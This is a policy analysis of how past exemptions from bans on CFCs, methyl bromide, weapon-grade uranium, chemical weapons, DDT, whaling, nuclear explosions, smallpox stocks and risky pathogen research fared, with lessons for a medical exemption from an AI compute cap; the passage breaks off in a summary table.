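Governments have run medical exemptions from other bans for decades, and their experience gives some indication of how an exemption would affect a compute cap. The exemption that let asthma inhalers use banned ozone-destroying gases ended after 20 years. The United States also stopped exporting weapon-grade uranium for medical isotopes. Exempt amounts of chemical weapons agents have stayed tiny. The exemption for DDT, which some countries still spray against malaria, is a less certain success.

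These outcomes could be due to good drafting, the arrival of substitutes, or a lack of demand for the banned material. It matters which, because a regulator can copy a well-written clause but can't guarantee that a substitute will appear.

### CFC inhalers

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries had to stop making and importing new CFCs by January 1, 1996, and developing countries by 2010. But many people with asthma relied on inhalers that used CFCs to push a measured puff of medicine into the lungs. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998) puts world use at about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year for 500 million inhalers, or 20 grams each.

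The treaty's members agreed on a test for exemptions in 1992, before the ban began. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and has no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Even then, a country may produce new CFCs only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and cannot get enough from existing stocks.

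Countries could not grant themselves exemptions. They had to apply at least nine months before the members' annual meeting. Experts then checked the amount requested, the available stocks and the progress of alternatives, and the members decided together. The experts also had to report which earlier exemptions no longer met the test.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists exemptions for 13,870 tonnes of CFCs in 1996, 3,321 in 2005 and 682 in 2009. The total rose to 2,488 tonnes in 2010, but only because the ban now applied to developing countries, which needed exemptions for the first time. UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee* estimates that actual use in inhalers was still falling, from 2,300 tonnes in 2009 to 2,000 in 2010. The last CFC exemptions, for 2015, totaled 258 tonnes, with 183 for inhalers in China and 75 for Russia's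 aerospace industry.

The inhaler exemption did not spread to similar products. The FDA noted that the members had granted no exemption for nasal steroid inhalers since the ban began, and patients could use water-based sprays instead.

The members were more generous with quantities. Russia requested 212 tonnes for inhalers in 2014, and the experts recommended half of that, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Yet the Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* lists a total of 297 tonnes for Russia that year, which matches the full 212 plus 85 for aerospace. The members also approved 1,000 tonnes for the United States in 2007, when the FDA considered only 167 necessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Essential Use Allocations for 2007* shows that companies received the smaller amount, so a second, domestic check kept American use well below the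 international limit.

Substitutes explain much of the decline. A CFC-free inhaler for salbutamol (albuterol in the US), a common quick-relief drug, went on sale in Britain in 1994. *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols* lists American launches of CFC-free inhalers from 1996 onward, with those for many other drugs coming only after 2000.

But the new inhalers did not replace the old ones on their own. They cost up to three times as much, and Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported that some manufacturers were reluctant to switch fully while the cheaper inhalers were available. The members had already added pressure in 2003, when they agreed to refuse further exemptions to any developed country that had not submitted, in time for a 2005 meeting, a plan for ending CFC salbutamol inhalers, according to a later Ozone Secretariat document. The approved tonnage fell by 57% between 2004 and 2005.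 The timing suggests that the pressure helped, though CFC-free inhalers were also becoming more common by then.

Commercial interests also shifted toward ending the exemption. The old inhalers came in generic and branded versions, while the replacements were all branded, according to Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. Companies that had invested in replacements could therefore charge more once the exemption ended. In 2014, IPAC, an association of inhaler manufacturers, congratulated the treaty's members on the nearly complete transition.

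Supply was another constraint. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP, 2009) warned that medical-grade CFCs might be hard to obtain after 2009. The ban had removed most other demand for CFCs, so few manufacturers had a reason to keep factories open for inhalers alone.

Patients paid part of the cost of the ban. The average price that privately insured Americans paid for an albuterol inhaler rose from $13.60 before the ban to $25 in 2008, then fell to $21 in 2010, according to OINDP News' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015). The share of patients using the inhalers fell by 0.92 percentage points, but hospital stays did not rise. The researchers did not know what happened to people without insurance, who had to pay the full price.

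Some patients also lost access to a product for years. Primatene Mist, an adrenaline inhaler that Americans could buy without a prescription, left the market in December 2011. Its maker struggled to reformulate it, and the replacement was not approved until November 2018, according to *A Dose-Ranging Study of Epinephrine Hydrofluroalkane Metered-Dose Inhaler (Primatene® MIST)*.

### Methyl bromide under the same treaty

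Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and stored crops. It also damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol banned most uses in developed countries from 2005 and in developing countries from 2015. The exemption for "critical" uses was agricultural rather than medical, but it is a good comparison with the inhaler exemption because the same governments granted it under a looser test.

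Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use of methyl bromide counts as critical only if the country requesting it determines that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that no feasible alternative suits the crop. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reviewed the claims about alternatives, but its mandate under the decision did not include reviewing the claims about markets.

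At first, most of the requested tonnage passed this test. For 2005, the members approved 16,050 tonnes, or 86% of what developed countries had requested, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The United States received 9,553 tonnes, which EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* puts at 37% of its 1991 consumption. That was more than the 30% the phase-out schedule had allowed it in each of the two years before the ban. New American production and imports stayed close to 30%, and stocks were meant to supply the rest.

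American companies reported stocks of 12,994 tonnes for 2004, more than the country's whole exemption for 2005. *Decision IX/6* permits new production only if existing stocks are insufficient, so a strict reading might have allowed none. TEAP points out that stocks are private property and that their owners may be holding them for other customers or for uses outside the ban. But the members approved far more new production than they would have if they had counted most of these stocks.

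Despite the looser test, the methyl bromide exemption shrank faster than the one for CFCs. These are the amounts that the members approved for developed countries:

| Years after the ban | CFCs, essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide, critical uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,870 | 16,050 |
| 3 | 9,882 | 6,990 |
| 6 | 7,134 | 2,343 |
| 9 | 3,321 | 484 |
| 12 | 937 | 35 |

After nine years, 24% of the original CFC exemption remained, compared with 3% of the methyl bromide exemption. The most likely reason is that many farmers could switch to another fumigant or grow plants without soil, whereas a company had to reformulate each inhaler and get it approved again. The wording of the test seems to have affected the exemption's initial size more than how fast it shrank. The table overstates the farmers' progress because some used old stocks, and TEAP thinks about 1,000 tonnes of unreported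 stocks may remain worldwide.

For 2025, the members approved only 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide, all for Canadian strawberry plants, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. In June 2025, Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the use of the chemical on soil before planting, Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

A separate exemption lets countries fumigate traded goods to kill foreign pests, as EPA's *Exemptions from the Class I Phaseout* explains. It requires no yearly approval and has no quantity limit, and countries still use thousands of tonnes a year under it. The farm exemption shrank and this one didn't, perhaps because only the farm exemption was reviewed yearly. But exporters may also have had less freedom than farmers to switch to alternatives, because many importing countries require fumigation.

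### Highly enriched uranium for medical isotopes

Doctors use technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, to take images of the heart, bones and other organs. It comes from molybdenum-99 (Mo-99), which most producers make by placing pieces of uranium, called targets, in a nuclear reactor. American hospitals use Mo-99 in more than 40,000 procedures a day, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Secretaries of Energy and Health and Human Services Jointly Certify Sufficient* (2021). Nobody can stockpile it, because half of it decays about every 66 hours, as the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016) explains.

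For decades, the large producers used highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235. American exports contained about 93%, a level high enough for use in a bomb. Low-enriched uranium is much safer, but it makes production less efficient and creates more waste.

In 1992, Congress restricted exports of highly enriched uranium through the Schumer Amendment. The US Code's *Further restrictions on exports* (2010) lists three conditions for sending the uranium to a research or test reactor. The reactor must have no usable low-enriched alternative, the recipient must promise to switch once it has one, and the US government must be actively developing one. An alternative counts as usable only if it would not greatly raise the reactor's running costs.

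Congress relaxed these conditions in 2005. Senator Richard Burr argued that foreign producers needed a secure supply of uranium to keep making isotopes for patients. Opponents replied that the 1992 rule had not interrupted supply. Amlin's *Hill Weakens Uranium Export Rules* reports that the Senate voted 52 to 46 to keep the rule, but House and Senate negotiators restored Burr's change and it became law. Von Hippel and Kahn attribute the change to a lobbying campaign by the isotope companies MDS Nordion and Mallinckrodt.

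The 2005 law waived the three conditions for medical exports to Belgium, Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Recipients still had to use the uranium only for isotopes, in reactors that already ran on low-enriched fuel or had agreed to convert. The exemption would end when producers could meet American needs without highly enriched uranium, at an added cost of less than 10%. But the law set no date for this, and a producer that delayed its own conversion would help prolong the exemption.

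The quantities were small by industrial standards. Von Hippel and Kahn report that Nordion imported about 20 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year from the United States, but the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as enough for a nuclear weapon. Later licences for European production allowed 6.2 kilograms in 2012, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017), and the panel's *U.S. HEU for medical isotope production in Europe* (2015) lists 7.8 kilograms for 2015.

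A second law, which took effect in January 2013, added a sunset clause to the exemption. Medical export licences would stop after seven years unless the Secretary of Energy certified that the world supply of Mo-99 made without highly enriched uranium was too small for American needs, and that exports were the most effective temporary remedy. The Secretary could delay the ban by no more than six years in total.

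The Secretary renewed it in January 2020 for up to two years. The government had already applied to send more than 4.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Belgium's Institute for Radioelements (IRE), according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2020). RadWaste Monitor (2020) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the licence in April but initially released only 2 kilograms and required a report on shipments. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States secures HEU-free supply of Mo-99* (2021) records no later medical licence. In December 2021, the government certified that supply was sufficient, and the ban took effect on January 2, 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021).

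By 2005, an American national laboratory had already found low-enriched uranium acceptable for making medical isotopes, and Argentina had switched to it, but some companies considered conversion too expensive. Of the five main suppliers in 2016, three still used only highly enriched uranium targets and a fourth used both kinds, according to the National Academies. One supplier estimated that conversion would cost each company $25 million to $40 million. By 2018, IRE was the only major producer still using highly enriched targets, according to the American Physical Society's *Neutrons for the Nation*.

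The deadline probably helped persuade the others, though public money made it easier to meet. The Department of Energy helped foreign producers convert and awarded more than $200 million in cost-shared agreements to build up U.S. production.

Once some producers had paid to convert, they had a reason to oppose the exemption. Mallinckrodt had lobbied for the 2005 exemption. In 2019 Curium, which had taken over Mallinckrodt's isotope business, asked regulators to refuse IRE a licence under that exemption. Curium complained that competing with IRE's cheaper product would cost it "millions of dollars per year" (Exchange Monitor, 2019).

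The exemption also ended partly because an aging Canadian reactor, which dated from 1957, stopped making Mo-99 in 2016. It had supplied Nordion's isotopes, and its planned replacements never went into service. This removed the largest known importer of American uranium targets without requiring it to convert.

The old reactor had also caused shortages, including one that Hansell describes during a long shutdown in 2007. The National Academies report that some shortages disrupted medical care. Since equipment failures could interrupt supply at any time, a deadline with no extension would have risked patients' health. The two-year delay avoided this risk but allowed a few more kilograms of exports.

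### Schedule 1 chemicals and saxitoxin

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons entirely. Its Schedule 1 lists the chemicals of greatest concern, including sarin, mustard gas and the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin. A few of these chemicals have medical uses. Mechlorethamine, a relative of mustard gas, was one of the first cancer drugs, and doctors still prescribe it as a gel for a rare skin lymphoma.

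A country may make or use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It must be able to justify the types and amounts, and it may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The treaty also limits where production can take place:

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit |
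|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | all four | one tonne, the national limit |
| One other facility per country | protective | 10 kg |
| Other approved facilities | research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Laboratories | research, medical, pharmaceutical | under 100 g each |

Governments approve their own facilities, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, inspects all of them except the laboratories. The laboratories do not have to declare such small amounts.

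The only notable relaxation concerned saxitoxin, which builds up in shellfish and can paralyze people who eat them. Laboratories need tiny samples of the toxin to test for it. The treaty required the sending and receiving governments to give 30 days' notice before any Schedule 1 chemical crossed a border, which could delay tests. In 1999, after a proposal from Canada, the members changed the rule so that governments only have to give notice by the time of the transfer for shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. The overall limits did not change, and the recipient still cannot pass the toxin on to a third country.

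The exemption has stayed narrow for almost 30 years, and in 2019 the members added more nerve agents to Schedule 1. But medical demand has never put much pressure on the limits. A 60-gram tube of the lymphoma gel contains about 10 milligrams of mechlorethamine, so one facility's 10-kilogram limit is enough for a million tubes. No large industry wants a higher limit, so this case is weak evidence that such a limit would survive pressure from one. The burden on medicine also appears small, mostly paperwork and delay.

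The same treaty's exemption for law enforcement, which has no fixed limit on quantity, caused a long dispute. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theater to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed about whether the exemption covered such drugs until 2021, when a majority voted that it does not cover using them as aerosols. A numerical limit might have prevented some of this dispute, but police and armies also wanted these drugs more than anyone wants ricin.

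### DDT for malaria control

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, bans DDT in farming but lets countries produce and use it against insects that spread disease. The exemption applies only when a country follows World Health Organization guidelines and has no alternative that is locally safe, effective and affordable.

Each country judges for itself whether it meets this test. It notifies the treaty's secretariat, which adds it to a public register. Every three years, the country reports how much DDT it uses. The members regularly review whether the world still needs DDT, but the exemption has no limit on quantity and no end date.

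DDT use has declined slowly. Henk van den Berg and colleagues estimated in 2017 that it fell 30%, from about 5,400 tonnes in 2001 to about 3,800 in 2014. Most of the remaining use was in India, where a state-owned company is the last known producer. India missed its target of stopping by 2020.

South Africa's experience helps explain why the members set no end date. In 1996, it replaced DDT with another type of insecticide, but a mosquito resistant to the replacement returned. Malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The country then brought DDT back and introduced better drugs, and cases fell sharply. Nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from DDT, but a fixed deadline might have led to many deaths. Continued use can also harm health, because people who live in sprayed houses absorb DDT and mothers pass it on in breast milk.

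The DDT exemption is only a partial success. It has kept its original purpose, and countries have largely stopped using DDT on crops, although some has probably been diverted from health programs to farms. But the exemption has not ended, and it shrank far more slowly than those for inhalers and methyl bromide. Any of three things could explain the slow decline: DDT is cheap, insects can become resistant to its substitutes, and no outside body has to approve each year's supply.

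### Design, substitutes or low demand

Uranium is the best evidence that design can matter. Producers had a substitute in 2005, but most did not adopt it until a deadline was approaching. The same history also shows the risk of relying on design alone. The conditions set in 1992 were strict, yet Congress removed them for the main medical producers 13 years later, after two of them lobbied for the change.

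The effects of an exemption's design and of substitutes are also hard to separate, because an exemption that is due to end gives companies a reason to develop substitutes. An isotope producer would probably not spend $25 million on conversion if it expected to buy weapon-grade uranium forever. Inhaler companies knew from the start that their exemption depended on the lack of an alternative. If these exemptions had been permanent, the substitutes might have arrived later or stayed a small part of the market.

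While beneficiaries of an exemption may campaign for more exemptions, companies that sell a substitute can also lobby against it, as Curium did. This happens only if the substitute costs more than the banned product, so that companies that have switched lose business to competitors that haven't. Nobody stood to profit in this way from ending the exemption for ricin research, and hardly anyone wanted to expand it either.

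A compute cap would probably resemble the uranium case more than the chemical weapons case. Many companies value large training runs, so demand for an exemption would be high, and the hospitals' tuberculosis model would need the same chips as a chatbot. Smaller models could be the substitute, at least for protein work, where they already perform well.

The comparison is limited because a trained model remains after its exemption expires, and anyone with a copy can keep using it. Patients use up inhalers, and medical isotopes decay within days, so the exempt material soon disappeared or stopped being useful when those exemptions ended.

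## Exemptions from other bans that lasted, widened or served as cover

Exemptions from other bans have lasted longer than planned, grown beyond their first purpose, or protected the activity the ban was meant to stop. Japan killed more than 17,000 whales under an exemption for research, and India called its first nuclear explosion peaceful. The World Health Organization (WHO) planned to destroy the last smallpox virus in 1993, but two laboratories still keep it. Two other cases are harder to judge. The United States paused risky virus research but let almost half of the paused projects continue, and a 14-day limit on embryo research held for decades before scientists asked to extend it.

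### Whaling for scientific research

Fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. Article VIII lets any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". The government must report its permits to the International Whaling Commission, and a scientific committee comments on them in advance, but nobody outside the country can refuse one. Whalers may also sell the meat from whales killed under these permits.

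Japan made little use of this exemption while commercial whaling was legal. WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures* counts 840 whales killed under Japanese research permits in the 31 years before the ban, or about 27 a year. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan formally objected, which would have freed it from the ban, but withdrew the objection in 1986 under American pressure. The next season it began a research program in the Antarctic.

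These figures come from the International Whaling Commission's *Total Catches*, with each Antarctic season counted under the year it began:

| Year | Antarctic | North Pacific | Japan's total research catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 273 | 0 | 273 |
| 1995 | 440 | 100 | 540 |
| 2005 | 866 | 377 | 1,243 |
| 2010 | 173 | 272 | 445 |
| 2014 | 0 | 196 | 196 |
| 2018 | 334 | 306 | 640 |

From 1987 to 2019 the total was 17,637 whales, about 550 a year, or 20 times the rate before the moratorium.

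Some of the research was real. The Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese foundation that ran the programs, lists 73 papers for 1989 to 1995 in *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017). It marks 34 as peer-reviewed, though several of those needed no dead whales and one argued for scientific whaling. But the Institute also acknowledges that a major focus of the programs was to gather data for a future return to commercial whaling, so the exemption helped prepare for the activity that the moratorium had stopped.

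Australia took Japan to court in 2010 over its second Antarctic whaling program, JARPA II. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the program involved research at all, and then whether its design, including the number of whales killed, was reasonable for its stated aims. The court declined to define scientific research or to judge how important Japan's research questions were.

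JARPA II involved research, but its catch numbers made little sense. Its target was about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double that of the earlier program, although the two programs' aims overlapped considerably. It also aimed to kill 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year, but in seven seasons it killed a total of 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan left the targets unchanged and maintained that it could still get useful results from the smaller catch, which suggested that the targets had been too high. By then the program had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which addressed the program's objectives. The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. They ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4 and ordered it to revoke the permits.

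Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic the following season. It then began a new research program, which the ruling did not forbid, with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention, ended its research catches, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan (2020) blamed its departure on members that would not accept any whaling. The Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese think tank, points out that by leaving, Japan also lost the legal protection for research whaling on the high seas. The commercial catch was between 270 and 307 whales a year from 2020 to 2022, less than half the research catch of 2018.

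Article VIII clearly let Japan hunt whales on a large scale while it was formally bound by the moratorium. The number of whales killed because of the exemption is less certain, since Japan had other ways to keep hunting. Norway kept its objection to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Without a research exemption, Japan might have done the same or left the convention decades earlier.

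Few other countries used the exemption. Iceland killed about 90 whales a year under research permits from 1986 to 1989 and exported most of the products to Japan, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024), a campaign document. South Korea and Norway killed smaller numbers. The moratorium is still in force after 40 years. A resolution that could have led to a return to commercial whaling failed at the commission's meeting in Hobart this autumn, according to Alberts's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

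A compute cap that let each government decide which training runs were medical would have the same weakness as Article VIII. A regulator could use the court's test to ask the hospitals why tuberculosis research needs 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without having to decide how important the research is. The judges also accepted that Japan could sell whale meat to pay for research, but not that it could kill more whales to raise more money. By the same reasoning, the hospitals could charge for access to their model but could not make it larger so that it would sell better.

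### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors or to free natural gas trapped in rock. The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973 and found no commercial use for the explosions, partly because the gas came out radioactive. The Soviet Union carried out about 120, some to create underground storage or put out fires at gas wells.

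The 1963 test ban forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. American negotiators had wanted an exception for peaceful uses but gave it up. Underground explosions remained legal for any purpose.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them "or other nuclear explosive devices". In return, Article V promises these countries the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a low price. The nuclear powers were to keep control of the devices, but none of them ever supplied such an explosion.

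In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A second treaty in 1976 set the same limit for individual peaceful nuclear explosions. Without that limit, either side could have tested a larger weapon by presenting it as a peaceful explosion, such as an excavation.

On May 18, 1974, India set off its first nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept any nuclear explosion as peaceful, but the supply agreement did not explicitly forbid one. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the work, said that the device had been a bomb. India openly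 tested nuclear weapons the following year.

The exemption probably did not cause the test. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it didn't need Article V, and it had strong reasons to want a weapon after losing a war to China in 1962 and seeing China test a bomb in 1964. But India did gain a respectable way to describe its test, using a term that both superpowers had spent years promoting. This may have softened the response abroad, although Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the main exporting countries formed a group to tighten controls.

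The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. During the negotiations, China asked for an exemption for peaceful explosions, then settled for a clause that allows a review conference to consider one. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and any amendment would have to prevent military benefits. The first conference would come ten years after the treaty enters into force, and the treaty has not yet entered into force.

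Negotiators closed this exemption because a device that can dig a harbor can also destroy a city, and a country that tests it for digging also learns about weapons. A general-purpose model trained for medicine raises the same problem.

### Smallpox virus kept for research

Smallpox killed about a quarter to a third of the people it infected (Tanne, 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*). After WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. The only known stocks are at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and at a Russian state laboratory.

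WHO first set 1993 as the date for destroying the smallpox virus stocks, but delayed under pressure from the United States and other rich countries (The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*). In 1996 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, set a new date, then repeatedly postponed it, according to Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?*. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorized "further, temporary, retention" because the research would not be finished that year. In 2007 members asked for a major review of the research, to be discussed in 2011 (WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019)). After two days of heated debate in 2011, they postponed destruction for another three years, according to KFF, a health policy organization. The United States had wanted a five-year delay.

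In its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed continuing to keep the virus, on the unanimous advice of its expert committee, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The virus was originally due to be destroyed 31 years earlier.

People who want to destroy the smallpox stocks argue that an accident or theft could restart the disease, and that most people now have no immunity because vaccination ended decades ago. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, caught it from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Those who want to keep the stocks argue that someone may have hidden samples, and that researchers need the live virus to develop vaccines, drugs and tests.

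The United States approved two smallpox drugs, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021, after researchers tested both against the live virus. How well they would work in an outbreak is uncertain because there are no smallpox patients to test them on. In 2024 a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that tecovirimat did not heal the sores of mpox, a related disease, faster than a placebo.

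In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. People who want to keep the smallpox stocks can now argue that destroying them would not remove the danger. Their opponents can reply that researchers no longer need the stocks, since they could rebuild the virus if necessary.

The exemption has lasted much longer than planned, and its purpose has widened a little. The expert committee now cites mpox as well as smallpox as a reason to keep the virus. But no more laboratories have acquired the virus, and WHO must approve all research that uses it. WHO says its inspectors visit each site every two years, most recently Atlanta in April and May 2026. No outbreak has come from either site since the stocks were brought together.

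The deadline had little force because the Assembly could extend it as often as it liked, and the two countries that held the virus led the campaign to keep it. The American law on uranium for medical isotopes allowed no more than six years of extensions. A sunset clause for medical AI should set a similar maximum, or each renewal may lead to another. The long delay was not necessarily a mistake, though, because members could reasonably have changed their minds as the research produced drugs, and destroying the virus, unlike keeping it, would have been hard to reverse.

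### The American pause on pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, for instance to spread more easily between mammals. Scientists do it to prepare vaccines and to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

On October 17, 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals through the air. A footnote allowed the head of a funding agency to let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". It required no outside approval and set no limit on the number of projects.

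The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and 10 of them later received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. That is 48%, a high rate for an exception reserved for urgent needs. The agencies may have been lenient, or the pause may have been defined too broadly and stopped work it was not meant to cover. The number of approvals alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a regulator should publish the reason for each exemption.

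Officials had hoped to agree on a permanent policy within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It ended on December 19, 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a review process for research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, called the new policy a way of "regularizing the process". In effect, case-by-case permission, which had been an exception to the pause, became the normal procedure.

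The 2017 policy did add a test for alternatives, which required scientists to convince HHS that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a loophole, because some questions can be answered only by a dangerous experiment. For example, the most direct way to find out whether a certain flu strain could become highly contagious is to make it so. An AI developer could pass a similar test by asking what a very large model would learn from tuberculosis genomes. The regulator should therefore apply the test to the health goal, such as a shorter treatment, which a smaller model might also achieve.

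HHS reported that only three projects went through the new policy's review, and the earlier pause had covered two of them. Critics also objected that the policy required the risks to be "justified" by the benefits, without saying that the benefits had to be greater.

American policy has since become much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and 40 projects were suspended. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* describes the policy that followed in the summer of 2026. The policy applies to all pathogens instead of a short list and denies federal money to seven kinds of research, including work that would help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. An independent board will review doubtful projects, which the funding agency used to do. An institution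 that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

The stricter policy is holding up medical research. Huxiu reports that the 40 projects remain suspended and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the stopped work is on antibodies. Even scientists who favor tighter regulation worry that the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)). Lipsitch, who has long favored tighter regulation, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict.

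The Covid-19 pandemic and the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory did far more to cause this change than the 2014 exception did. But officials who had approved nearly half of the paused projects were poorly placed to argue that their judgment was enough. A medical exemption from a compute cap could lose public support in the same way after an accident, even one unrelated to any exempted model.

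### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids research on human embryos without a license. No license may allow an embryo to be kept after 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells marking the body's future head-to-tail axis. Before it forms, an embryo can split into twins, so some people regard its appearance as the beginning of an individual. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had proposed the limit in 1984, partly because a precise number would reassure the public. At least a dozen countries now have a similar law.

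Britain's 14-day limit has held for more than three decades, but for most of that time it did not restrict research in practice, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. That year, teams in Britain and the United States reached 12 or 13 days and stopped the experiments because of the limit.

The permitted purposes did widen, although the 14-day limit stayed the same. The 1990 Act allowed research on infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. In 2001 Parliament added research on serious diseases in general, which opened the way to work on embryonic stem cells.

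Proposals to relax the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab came once scientists could grow them that long. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden experiments and called for public discussion. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024. Legislators in each country would have to approve the change.

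Supporters of a longer limit point out that organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, when many miscarriages and birth defects originate. After 28 days, scientists can learn more from tissue donated after abortions, which is a reason to set the new limit there. An embryo at that stage is still far from being able to feel pain.

Opponents reply that scientists can now reach the limit and want to pass it, but nothing about the embryo has changed since 1984. Scientists may also want to pass a 28-day limit once they can reach it. They can also build models of embryos from stem cells, which may answer some of the questions without real embryos.

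On balance, this looks more like revision than slippage. The proposals are public, give a reason for the new number, and need a vote in parliament. Nobody has stretched the existing law to cover longer experiments. Opponents have a point about timing, because a limit that nobody can reach has not been tested. Medical work would test a compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP immediately, but not a cap of 10²⁷, since the largest biomedical models use less than 1/400 of that amount. A lack of exemption requests under the higher cap would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would hold once medical developers could reach it.

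### Nine exemptions compared

The table combines these five exemptions with the four main ones from the previous section. It omits methyl bromide, which served as a comparison for the inhalers.

| Exemption | Who decides | Quantity limit | Test for alternatives | End date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs for inhalers | treaty members, after expert review | set for each year | yes | none, but needs regular renewal | ended after 20 years |
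| Weapon-grade uranium for isotopes | US government | set in each license | yes, but waived for main producers in 2005 | seven years from 2013, plus at most six | ended in 2022 |
| Schedule 1 chemicals | each government, with international inspection | one tonne per country | no | none | stayed very small |
| DDT against malaria | each government | none | yes, judged by the user | none | slow decline |
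| Whaling for research | each government | none in the treaty | none in the treaty | none | 17,637 whales killed by Japan |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | the nuclear powers | 150 kilotons each, from 1976 | no | none | cover for India's test, then banned in the 1996 treaty |
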